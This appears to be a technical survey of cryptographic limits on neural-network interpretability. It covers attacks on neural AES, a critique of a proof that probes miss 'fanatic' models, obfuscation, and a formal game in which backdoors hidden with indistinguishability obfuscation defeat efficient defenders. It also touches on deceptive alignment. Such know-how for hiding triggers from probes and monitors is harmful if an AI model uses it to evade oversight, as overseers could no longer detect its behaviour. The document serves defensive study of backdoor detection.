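which equals |x − k|. An attacker can set x to a small number ε and then to −ε. If k = 0, the gate outputs ε both times, so the final ciphertext is also the same both times. If k = 1, the gate outputs 1 − ε and then 1 + ε, and the ciphertexts usually differ. Repeating this for each input bit takes a number of queries proportional to the length of the key. In the group's experiments, attacks with such inputs broke the full AES-128 cipher every time.

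Extracting a secret from a network can require exponentially fewer queries when the inputs can be real numbers instead of bits. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on the same work, Shamir considers a network that is positive on one secret string of n bits and 0 on all the others. For the string 101, the single neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is enough. Finding the string takes on the order of 2^n binary queries, since every wrong guess returns 0, but only n real-valued ones. The attacker sets every input to 0.5, then adds n to one input at a time. A positive output means that the corresponding bit is 1.

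It is less clear whether these attacks can recover the whole of a longer key. In *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, Kim (2026) reports recovering the master key in linear time for all three AES key lengths. But in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) write that the known attacks obtain only the first round key, which is half of a 256-bit key. Their own attack on the other half takes about 2^39 queries.

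Gerault and colleagues also found a defence, which rounds the network's inputs towards 0 and 1 and forces the output to 0 if any input lies in a middle band between them. They prove that real-valued queries then reveal no more about the key than binary queries do, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Kim and Lee found an input value that the rounding fails to turn into a bit on actual hardware. They used it to recover the first round key of the protected AES-128 network, which is the whole AES-128 key, in 128 queries. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, including 64-bit floating point. Adding a step that clamps the inputs blocks the attack, but nobody has proved the whole construction secure at finite precision.

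People who use a language model through a chat window can only send tokens, so the limit on binary queries applies to them. A tool that can feed arbitrary vectors into the first layer has more power than the definition of a PRF allows for, even without access to the weights.

### The key in the weights

A tool that has the weights may not need to query the network. When the key is fixed, the term ReLU(x − k) in the XOR gate becomes a neuron with weight 1 and bias −k. Anyone who can see the first layer can read off the key bits, since a bias of 0 means k = 0 and a bias of −1 means k = 1. The security guarantee of a PRF covers only attackers who do not have the key, so it does not apply to anyone who has the weights of a plainly built network.

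The proof fails for tools that read weights because the distinguisher has no weights to give them. It has only query access to an unknown function. That is enough to test a query-only tool, since the distinguisher can pass the tool's queries to the function and return the answers. To test a tool that reads weights, it would have to supply weights that compute the function. If the function is F_k, writing those weights down requires the key, which the distinguisher does not have. If the function is truly random, no network of reasonable size computes it.

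A tool with the weights can run the network on a fresh input to see what it outputs, however well someone has disguised the key. The claim about prediction therefore fails for such a tool, and a better proof could not fix it.

Cryptographers have studied this situation for over twenty years, because companies want software to decrypt films or approve payments on devices that customers control. In *A Tutorial on White-box AES*, Muir describes the "white-box" attacker as someone who sees the inputs, the outputs and every intermediate computation, and who usually wants to extract the key. Designers try to prevent that by spreading the key across lookup tables and scrambling the values that pass between them.

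These defences have a poor record. Bos and Michiels describe an attack that records the values a program handles as it runs. The attacker guesses part of the key, calculates an intermediate value under each guess, and looks for the guess whose predicted values correlate best with the recordings. They used this method to extract the key from every white-box implementation then publicly available. The attack is similar to probing a network's activations, and it does not require the attacker to understand the program first. In a 2017 contest, designers submitted 94 programs with a hidden AES key. Attackers broke all of them, though the strongest lasted 28 days.

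This record covers hand-made disguises, so it does not rule out better ones. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the subject of the next section, has a mathematical guarantee that these designs lacked.

### A proposed proof that probes must fail

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that pseudorandomness does limit tools that read activations. The paper contrasts two kinds of harmful model. A "liar" represents its behaviour as harmful and conceals this, which leaves a conflict in its activations that a probe can find. A "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good, so there is no conflict. Haralambiev claims to prove that no polynomial-time probe can detect a fanatic whose behaviour depends on a sufficiently complex trigger.

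The proof uses a PRF family F_k and a rule g that turns an input x and a string r into a single bit. The rule must be balanced, meaning that for every x it gives 1 for exactly half of all strings r. Taking the first bit of r is one example. The model behaves as follows:

- If g(x, F_k(x)) = 1, it gives the harmful response B(x).
- Otherwise, it gives the harmless response A(x).

The inputs that lead to harmful responses form the trigger set T_k. The theorem concerns algorithms that have access to the model and output a classifier h, which predicts whether a new input is in T_k. If F_k is secure, no efficient algorithm can produce an h that is noticeably more than 50% accurate for every key.

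To prove this, suppose such an algorithm exists, and give a distinguisher query access to an unknown function G. Whenever the algorithm queries the model on x, the distinguisher looks up G(x) and returns B(x) or A(x) according to g. It then tests the algorithm's classifier on fresh inputs. If G is a PRF, the classifier beats chance. If G is random, the balance condition makes each fresh label an independent coin flip, so the classifier is right about half the time. The argument is correct for algorithms that only query the model. Haralambiev's definition of the task also allows white-box access, which the proof doesn't cover because the distinguisher never supplies any weights.

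A corollary extends the result to probes. Let z(x) be the model's activations on input x, and let the probe be σ(w·z(x) + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The corollary assumes that z(x) is computable in polynomial time and that w and b are learned from polynomially many examples. Since the probe is also quick to compute, Haralambiev treats P(x) = Probe(z(x)) as an efficient classifier and applies the theorem to it.

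This step fails because computing z(x) requires the key. The model's owner can compute the activations quickly, but the distinguisher has only G(x), the final value of the pseudorandom function, not the intermediate values. It can neither train the probe nor run it on fresh inputs, so there is no contradiction with the security of F_k.

The same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that the model cannot exist. A procedure that runs the model on x and reports whether the response was B(x) takes polynomial time and, as long as A(x) and B(x) differ, predicts T_k perfectly. If the theorem applied to any efficient procedure, even one with the key built in, it would rule out this procedure and therefore the model it runs.

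The corollary holds for activations that the distinguisher can compute without the key, such as the token embeddings that enter the first layer, because they contain no more information than the input. The paper extends its claim to nonlinear probes because a network can represent a PRF but cannot learn one from polynomially many examples. That reasoning applies to a classifier that sees only inputs, but not to a probe on later layers, which sees values the model has already computed with the key.

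The last layer's activations determine the model's output, so they must reveal which behaviour it will produce. A simple model might have a unit t that is 1 for triggering prompts and 0 for others. A linear probe with weight 10 on t and a bias of −5 would output 0.993 for triggering prompts and 0.007 for others. A model could spread this information over many units, but its output would still have to depend on it. In a language model, the score of each possible next token is a linear function of the last layer's activations. If harmful responses always start with one token and harmless ones with another, and the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the difference between the two scores is a linear probe that is never wrong. It detects a harmful response before anyone sees it, but only once the model is processing a triggering prompt.

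Haralambiev concedes part of this in the paper's appendix, explaining that the analysis treats the network's internal computation of the trigger as a black box, on the assumption that the weights hide how it works. Extending the analysis formally to white-box access would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and Haralambiev leaves that extension as a conjecture. But no form of obfuscation can hide the choice of behaviour from a probe on the last layer, since an obfuscated model still has to produce the same response.

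The trigger in the proof is also easy to notice, because the balance condition makes the model misbehave on about half of all inputs. The chance that 20 random prompts would all miss the behaviour is about one in a million. A query-only tool can therefore discover that many inputs are harmful, even though the theorem prevents it from predicting which ones. If the trigger were rare, the theorem would need a different measure of success, because a classifier that always answered "harmless" would be almost perfectly accurate.

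The paper's experiment used models that turned hostile when a user asked about losing weight. In the middle layers of the language model Mistral 7B, a probe flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. Both models learned to react to a simple topic, so the experiment did not test pseudorandomness.

### Goals and levels of access

A tool that has the weights may be able to find even a rare trigger. The network in the earlier example misbehaves when the first 40 bits of F_k(x) are 0. If F_k is AES, anyone with the key can choose a block that begins with 40 zeros and decrypt it to get a triggering input in one step.

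Some triggers do stay secret when someone inspects the weights, but they rely on other cryptography. Shamir discusses networks that verify digital signatures. The signer produces a signature with a private key, and the network checks it with a public key. If a valid signature triggers the hidden behaviour, the weights contain only the public key, which does not help anyone forge a signature. A tool might recognise the signature check in plain weights and conclude that a trigger exists without being able to produce an example.

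To certify that a network lacks a behaviour, a tool has to show that the behaviour occurs on no input. With only query access, this is infeasible even without cryptography. Suppose a tool makes q queries, finds nothing wrong and issues a certificate. If someone had changed the network's output on one random input out of 2^n, the tool would have missed the change with probability at least 1 − q/2^n. When the tool has the weights, the obstacle is the worst-case NP-hardness described earlier, which does not depend on cryptographic keys.

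It is harder to define what counts as describing a mechanism. With only query access, the PRF argument rules out any description that predicts fresh outputs better than chance. It also rules out reliably recognising that the network runs a cipher, because that alone would distinguish it from a random function. With plain weights, a tool can in principle recover both the algorithm and the key, which together are a complete description.

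Access to training makes most of these goals even easier, because the training data may include examples of the trigger. The table shows where an argument from PRF security applies, assuming that queries consist of bits or tokens and that the weights are not obfuscated.

| Goal | Query access | Weight access | Training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a fresh output | Applies: no better than chance | Does not apply: run the network | Does not apply: run the network |
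| Find a rare trigger | Applies: little better than random sampling | Does not apply: the key may reveal triggers, though a signature check can still protect them | Does not apply: the data or a stored signing key may reveal triggers |
| Certify an absence | Not needed: counting is enough | Does not apply: the known obstacle is worst-case hardness | Does not apply: worst-case hardness remains |
| Describe the mechanism | Applies to any description that predicts outputs | Does not apply: the key is readable | Does not apply: the seed may also give the key |

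## Obfuscation: networks whose weights hide what they compute

Any tool that reads the weights of a plainly built network can find its key. An obfuscator, which rewrites a program to hide how it works, might prevent this. If reading the rewritten code helped a tool no more than running it, the limits on query-only tools would also apply to tools with full access to the weights.

### The virtual black box

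Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this hope into a definition. A virtual black-box obfuscator O takes a circuit C and returns a circuit O(C) that computes exactly the same function and is at most polynomially larger. To define security, they compare an adversary A, who holds O(C), with a simulator S, who knows the size of C but can otherwise only query it. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S such that, for every circuit C,

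| Pr[A outputs 1 given O(C)] − Pr[S outputs 1 when querying C] | is negligible.

The adversary outputs a single bit, such as the answer to "does this network run a cipher?" Longer outputs would make the definition trivially impossible to meet, because the adversary could copy out O(C), a working program for the function. No efficient simulator could produce such a program for a pseudorandom function from queries alone.

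Barak and colleagues proved that even the one-bit version is impossible for programs in general. Their proof relies on the fact that anyone who has a program's code can give it to another program as input. It uses two secret strings, α and β, of k bits each. Program C returns β on input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

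Anyone who holds both programs, however well disguised, can run D on the code of C and get 1. If C is replaced by a program that always returns zeros, D outputs 0 (unless β happens to be all zeros), so they can tell whether C has been replaced. Someone limited to queries would have to guess α or β to notice any difference, and with k = 128, a million queries succeed with a probability of only about 2^-108. Barak and colleagues get a single program that no obfuscator can protect by joining C and D and adding an input bit that selects between them.

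Circuits need more care because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated C may be too long for D to read. Barak and colleagues replace D with a circuit that outputs the encrypted bits of α, performs logic operations on encrypted bits, and reveals α to anyone who submits an encryption of β. Someone with the code of C can then evaluate C on the encrypted α one gate at a time, without decrypting anything, and submit the resulting encryption of β. The encryption requires one-way functions, but an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator for all circuits would itself imply that they exist. So no such obfuscator exists, whether or not one-way functions do.

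The impossibility result also applies to obfuscators that only have to handle TC0 circuits, under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring. Considering only shallow networks therefore doesn't make ideal obfuscation possible.

Some of these results favor interpretability. Barak and colleagues construct pseudorandom families for which anyone can efficiently compute the key from any program that evaluates the function. Querying such a function reveals nothing useful about it, but a tool with access to the network's weights can always recover the key, however the designer tried to hide it. These families are contrived, but they show that pseudorandomness alone does not guarantee that a function can be hidden in a network's weights.

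The impossibility result does not rule out virtual black-box obfuscation for narrower classes of programs. In *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, Wichs and Zirdelis achieve it for programs that run a computation on their input and check whether the result equals a target value. For general programs, cryptographers have settled for a weaker guarantee.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

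Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also preserves the function exactly. Its security condition is that if two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than negligible advantage.

Two ways of computing XOR have already come up, ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). They agree on all four pairs of bits. If we write both as Boolean circuits, pad them to the same size and obfuscate them, no efficient tool can tell which formula we started from. (On real inputs the formulas differ. At a = b = 0.5 the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the translation into Boolean circuits matters.)

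If some circuit computes a function without exposing a secret, then iO also hides the secret in any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Otherwise, the obfuscations of the two circuits would be distinguishable. But if every circuit for the function exposes the secret, as with the contrived pseudorandom families above, iO cannot hide it.

With unlimited time, iO would be easy. The obfuscator could write out the truth table, which is identical for all equivalent circuits. The difficulty is to do something similar in polynomial time. A candidate construction appeared in 2013, but cryptographers had to base it and its successors on new assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes:

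- Learning with errors (LWE): it is hard to solve a system of linear equations over a finite field when every equation contains a small error.
- Learning parity with noise over large prime fields: it is also hard when most of the equations are exact but a small random fraction are completely wrong.
- Very simple pseudorandom generators exist. They stretch n bits to n^(1+τ) bits for some constant τ > 0, and each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
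- The decision linear assumption: a relative of the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds in certain groups built from elliptic curves.

The proof requires these problems to be subexponentially hard. Jain and colleagues later removed the need for LWE. The decision linear assumption fails against quantum computers, which can compute discrete logarithms efficiently. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several iO candidates that would withstand quantum attackers, including one from 2025 that relies on a new variant of LWE. So iO probably exists, though the known constructions are far too slow for networks of practical size.

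### Removing one point from a pseudorandom function

iO hides the differences between equivalent circuits, but on its own it does not guarantee that a key stays secret. Cryptographers usually combine it with a puncturable pseudorandom function. This has a second kind of key, the punctured key, which evaluates the function everywhere except at one chosen input. To someone who has only the punctured key, the value at that input looks random.

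Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan, in *Functional Signatures and Pseudorandom Functions*, show that the Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree already has this feature. Suppose the inputs have three bits and we want to puncture at 010. The ordinary key is the label at the root, from which anyone can compute all eight leaves. The punctured key instead consists of three labels further down:

| Label in the punctured key | Inputs it can evaluate |
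|---|---|
| Node 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| Node 00 | 000, 001 |
| Node 011 | 011 |

The holder of the punctured key can compute the label for every input except 010. The labels for 010 and 011 are the two halves of the generator's output on the label at node 01. The holder doesn't have the label at node 01, and it looks random to them by the same argument applied one level up. Because the generator is secure, the label for 010 also looks random to them, even though they have the label for 011.

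In general, a punctured key contains one label for each bit of the input. With 128-bit inputs and 128-bit labels, the key takes 2 kilobytes and covers all but one of the 2^128 inputs. Anyone who reads the key can see which input is missing, so a designer who wants to hide that input has to obfuscate the program containing the key.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) use these tools to study a question close to interpretability. Suppose someone has altered a network so that it behaves differently on a secret trigger input. Given the network's weights and one input, can we tell whether that input is the trigger?

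They formalise this as a game about a class F of functions from n bits to one bit:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f in F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* in F. It must disagree with f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
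4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender must decide which.

The defender receives a complete description of the function, which corresponds to having access to a network's weights, and can draw more inputs from D. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. It is efficiently defendable if the method runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and works whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

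Christiano and colleagues give the defender a specific input because earlier work proved that, for some classes of model, backdoors can be undetectable to someone who has only the model.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick any two similar functions and an input on which they differ, and call either function the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored. The attacker also has to choose f before the trigger x* is drawn. Otherwise, for the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could let f output 1 at x* and let f* output 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function with a single random 1 and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess. The attacker would in effect have removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting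 one.

### How rare a backdoor must be

Whether a defender with unlimited time can succeed depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F produce all 2^d possible patterns of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's confidence can approach 1 exactly when ε = o(1/d), meaning ε times d tends to 0. The VC dimension of a neural network is at least roughly its number of weights, so in a network with a billion weights, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion for the defender to succeed.

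The defender estimates what a normal function would output on the suspicious input. Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 10^-6. The defender runs the given function on 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious one. If the prediction differs from the actual output, that counts as a vote for "backdoored". The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes the majority vote.

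If the function is backdoored, a sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f* differs from f. If it includes none, f and f* agree on the whole sample, and a classical prediction algorithm gets f(x*) wrong with probability at most d/200,001, or about 0.5%. This guarantee applies because the trigger x* is random, rather than picked by an attacker to be hard to predict. Voting across samples limits the effect of contaminated ones, but the same prediction error can recur in every vote, so the final bounds are somewhat looser. The defender errs at most 1% of the time on clean functions and 2% on backdoored ones, so it wins with probability at least 98.5%.

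No method can do much better when d times ε is large. The attacker can take d inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, choose f's outputs on them at random, and flip the output at x*. The new pattern is also random, so it shows no sign of the change. Under this attack, the defender's confidence is at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With d = 1,000, this limit is 99.95% at ε = 10^-6, but only 50.05% at ε = 10^-3.

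The 98.5% comes from a prediction algorithm that takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it for some classes. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples from any distribution and, with high probability, produce a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a chosen fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues use such a learner in the same voting scheme to show that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. For 99% confidence, the defender trains 922 hypotheses, each with a target error of one in 1,200, and takes a majority vote.

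### When reading is easier than learning

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model where every program can consult a public table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues take 2^n functions, each reading its outputs from its own part of the table. For nearly all of these functions, every hypothesis an efficient learner could produce is wrong on about half of the inputs, so the class can't be learned efficiently. Any two of the functions also disagree on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose, and a defender can win by always answering "clean".

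This feels like a technicality, so they extend the class to allow one exception. The description of each function in the extended class lists a member of the original class, one special input and the function's output on that input. The attacker can insert a backdoor by making x* the special input, but the defender can detect it by comparing the given input with the one in the description. The extended class is as hard to learn as the original. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table if one-way functions exist.

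Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree tests one input bit at each node until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to run the given tree once and check how deep the input goes. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the target confidence is 99% and ε is below 10^-10. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more with probability at most 1,000 × 2^-17, or less than 1%, so the defender rejects any input that goes that deep.

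We can show that this catches the trigger by considering all inputs that match x* on every bit that f or f* reads when evaluating x*. Both trees treat these inputs like x*, so the trees disagree on all of them. These inputs can make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs, so the two paths have a combined depth of at least 34. The path in f is probably no deeper than 16, in which case the path in f* has a depth of at least 18.

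Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The same idea can fail on other kinds of function. One might examine each gate of a Boolean formula and flag an input that causes a rare combination of signals. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four inputs, the original is f = x₃x₄, where writing two terms side by side means AND, and the backdoored version is

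f* = ((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ OR x₃x₄, which differs from f only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of inputs n. It gives a formula with one trigger, and every gate in the formula receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. In the multiplied-out version, the AND of the first n − 1 bits outputs 1 on the trigger but almost never otherwise. The original formula already contained this unusual mechanism, but it became visible only after rewriting, and hiding it took no cryptography.

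### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

For general polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible if iO and one-way functions exist. The attacker chooses a random key K and uses an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function F_K, which outputs one bit, as the original function. After receiving the trigger x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*. The backdoored function is an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key to compute F_K on every other input and returns a stored bit, the opposite of F_K(x*), on x*. It differs from the original on only one of the 2^n inputs.

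The proof compares f and f* with an intermediate circuit f̃, which contains the punctured key, as f* does, but stores the correct bit. In the three-bit example with x* = 010, f contains the root label in obfuscated form. Both f̃ and f* contain the labels at nodes 1, 00 and 011 and a stored bit, and they differ only in that bit.

No efficient defender can distinguish f from f̃, because they compute the same function and iO hides which circuit it started from (after padding to equal size). Nor can an efficient defender distinguish f̃ from f*. Even if they could read the punctured key and the stored bit directly, they could not tell whether the bit was the true value of F_K(x*) or its opposite, because both look random given the punctured key. The backdoored circuit with its trigger is therefore indistinguishable from the original with a random input, so an efficient defender cannot win with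 a probability noticeably above one half.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Circuits with descriptions of at most a billion bits have a VC dimension of at most a billion. With 100 input bits and ε = 2^-100, the earlier bound gives the defender about a 10^-20 chance of losing. The circuit contains the information needed to identify the trigger, so only the amount of computation needed to extract it protects the attacker.

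This theorem establishes part of what Haralambiev's argument about probes could not. Here the defender holds the entire circuit and can run it on any input, record the value at every gate and train probes on those values. The theorem covers all of this as long as it takes polynomial time. A polynomial-size ReLU network can copy the circuit gate by gate, so the result carries over to such networks when their inputs are bits.

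This result does not cover shallow networks. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. These include the constant-depth threshold circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, so it is unproven that a network of fixed depth could hide its computation this way, even in theory.

### What an obfuscated network still reveals

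Anyone can run the backdoored circuit on x* and see its output, but the obfuscation hides that the original circuit would have given the opposite output. This works because the function's normal outputs look random, so neither value is suspicious. If a 1 meant that a model inserted a vulnerability into someone's code, a reviewer could still find it there. The theorem is therefore most worrying for behaviour that people cannot judge by its result, and it gives little reason to doubt a monitor that recognises bad outputs when they occur.

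Obfuscation also does not hide average behaviour. A tool can run two networks and find any difference that shows up on a reasonable share of inputs. The security condition for iO applies only to circuits that agree on every input. In the theorem, puncturing extends the protection to circuits that differ on one input, but only when the output there is pseudorandom.

The secret also depends on the defender not having the original key K, which would let them compute F_K(x*) and compare it with the circuit's output. Christiano and colleagues draw a parallel with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly when cues suggest that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but find it more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense. Developers can observe all of training, so they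 may have something like the missing key, or could try to build an explanation alongside the model. The parallel is weakest for the random trigger, because a deceptive model need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. The researchers' voting defence may rely on the trigger being random, and it would also retrain a model by much the same process that produced the deception.

### Scrambling a small language model

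People also use "obfuscation" for much weaker techniques, some of which companies have proposed as lightweight ways to keep prompts private. Florencio and Barton (June 2025) tested one of these in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, using a 124-million-parameter model, the same size as GPT-2 small. They randomly permuted the numbers that identify tokens, kept the permutation fixed and secret, and trained the model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational text. They compared it with the standard GPT-2 small.

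The test was to complete sentences such as "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Dan gave an apple to", where the right answer is Sid. Researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Florencio and Barton used activation patching, which copies activations from a run that gives the right answer into a run on an altered sentence and measures how much this restores the right answer.

They found the same circuit in both models at the level of layers. The information that decides the answer is at the second mention of the subject in the early layers and later moves to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The first feed-forward layer was the only feed-forward layer with a large effect in either model.

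The finer details were less clear in the scrambled model. In standard GPT-2, two attention heads in layer 9 (units that move information between positions) strongly favoured the correct name. Patching the scrambled model showed no such consistent effect from these heads, and the influence was spread over more heads. The scrambled model's result also kept changing through layers 9 to 11, whereas the standard model's had mostly settled by layer 8. Florencio and Barton conclude that scrambling hinders fine-grained reverse engineering but preserves the broad computation.

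The scrambling may not have caused even these diffuse signals. Permuting the token numbers only changes the order of the rows in the model's embedding table. Those rows start out random, so training on permuted numbers is statistically the same as training on ordinary ones. The two models also had different training data and separate training runs, either of which could explain the signals. A fairer comparison would have used a second model trained on the same text with the ordinary numbering.

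A fixed permutation is essentially a substitution cipher. It hides the names of the tokens, but not how often they occur or how the network combines them. Florencio and Barton also cite an attack that recovered nearly 100% of users' prompts in linear time from a scheme that shuffles a model's hidden states.

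## What gradient descent cannot learn from examples

The circuits in the previous section hide a key that an attacker chose and built in, but gradient descent starts without one. If the training data contains only a pseudorandom function's inputs and outputs, no efficient training method can produce a network that predicts the function on new inputs. Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily.

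### Training as a distinguisher

Suppose a developer trains a network on a million examples (x, F_k(x)), with random inputs and a random key that the developer does not know, and the trained network gives the right output bit on 55% of fresh inputs. The same training procedure could then be used to distinguish F_k from a truly random function. Given an unknown function f, the distinguisher queries f on a million random inputs, trains the network on the answers and checks its accuracy on a few thousand fresh inputs, as in the earlier test for query-only tools. The network would be right about 55% of the time if f is F_k, but only about half the time if f is truly random. Training takes polynomial time, so this would break the PRF.

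A lecture in MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general proof. It works for any kind of hypothesis the learner outputs, as long as the hypothesis can be evaluated in polynomial time, so the result covers every architecture and optimiser. Servedio (2025) calls such results representation-independent in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

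Access to the weights does not help predict F_k on fresh inputs. Haralambiev's argument about probes failed because the distinguisher had no weights to give the probe. In this proof, the distinguisher trains the network itself, so it has every weight, activation and gradient. If an interpretability tool could extract a rule from the trained weights that predicted F_k on fresh inputs, then training the network and running the tool would be an efficient way to learn F_k, which the same proof rules out.

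The proof requires that the learner receive only inputs and outputs. If the training data also contained the key or the intermediate steps of the computation, the distinguisher could not produce matching data for an unknown function. But MIT lists special pseudorandom families that stay hard to learn even if the learner can label some of the examples itself, or can ask for the sum of the labels over an interval of its choice.

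The key also has to be random because, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, any single fixed function is trivially learnable by an "algorithm" that returns it. The result concerns only fresh inputs. A large enough network can memorise a million input-output pairs of a cipher and still do no better than chance on a new input.

### Gradients that barely depend on the target

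Parity functions are easy to learn without gradients. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 40 bits. For each bit i, let sᵢ be 1 if the bit is in the subset and 0 otherwise. If an input has 1s only in positions 3 and 7 and its label is 1, then s₃ + s₇ is odd. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. Fifty random examples determine all 40 unknowns with probability above 99.9%.

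This method fails if some labels are wrong. According to Servedio, the best known algorithm for learning noisy parities runs in time 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. But with clean labels the problem is easy, and small networks can represent the solution. One hidden layer of 21 ReLUs can compute the parity of 20 bits, using a construction that Shoshani and Shamir describe.

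Gradient descent nevertheless has great difficulty finding such a network. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, attribute this to how little the gradient depends on which parity is the target. The dependence is weak because any two different parities are uncorrelated. If bits are written as +1 and −1, a parity is the product of the chosen bits. The product of two different parities is then the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which averages to zero over random inputs.

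Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let g(x) be the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights. For a target h and the squared loss ½E[(p_w(x) − h(x))²], where E is the average over inputs, the gradient is

∇F_h(w) = E[p_w(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)].

The first term is the same for every target. For weight number j, the second term is E[h(x) gⱼ(x)], which measures how strongly the target correlates with the derivative gⱼ. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with each other. This is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, since the squared projections of a vector onto perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. If H is the family of possible targets, it follows that

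sum over h in H of E[h(x) gⱼ(x)]² ≤ E[gⱼ(x)²].

Dividing by the number of targets |H| and adding up over all weights gives

average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − E[p_w(x) g(x)]‖² ≤ G²/|H|,

where G² is the average of ‖g(x)‖². The variance of the gradient over the choice of target is at most the left-hand side, so it is also at most G²/|H|. Nothing in the derivation depends on the architecture, although G does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for common classification losses.

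There are about 1.4 × 10^11 parities of 20 out of 40 bits, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most G divided by the square root of this number, or about 2.7 millionths of G. There are only 9,880 parities of 3 out of 40 bits, and for these the same bound is 1% of G.

Suppose the optimiser receives each gradient to a precision of G/1,000, so that any smaller deviation from the common term is lost. At any given weights, the deviation is larger than this for at most 7 in a million of the parities. Over 10,000 steps, then, at most about 7% of the parities produce a deviation that large. For the rest, training follows the same path to the same weights, whichever parity was used to label the data. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a version of this argument for gradients computed on a finite training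 set.

Real optimisers estimate gradients from batches of examples rather than rounding them this way. Early in training, when the network's outputs are near zero, the estimate from a batch of B examples has a random error of roughly G/√B. Reducing this error to the size of the signal would take about 1.4 × 10^11 examples per batch, or an eighth of all possible 40-bit inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this in practice. They drew random parities on d bits and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, more than enough to represent any of them. Training slowed as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time. A similar bound holds for real-valued inputs when the target is a periodic function of their weighted sum, such as a high-frequency cosine wave in an unknown direction.

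### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, extend this analysis to targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. They define the cross-predictability of a distribution over functions with outputs +1 and −1 as

CP = E over F and F′ of (E over x of F(x) F′(x))²,

where F and F′ are two independent draws. It measures how well one random target predicts another. If every draw gives the same function, CP is 1. For a uniform choice among M uncorrelated functions, it is 1/M, because the two draws coincide with probability 1/M. The parities of 20 out of 40 bits therefore have a CP of about 7 × 10^-12.

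Pseudorandom families must also have negligible CP. If they didn't, a distinguisher with query access to f could tell the family from truly random functions. It would choose its own key k′ and two random inputs x and x′, then check whether f(x)F_k′(x) equals f(x′)F_k′(x′). If f comes from the family, the products match with probability (1 + CP)/2. If f is truly random, the probability is within 2^-n of one half. So the limits on gradient descent apply to PRFs, as does the general exclusion.

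The main negative result concerns gradient descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the weights at each step. If each step uses m fresh examples, the final accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

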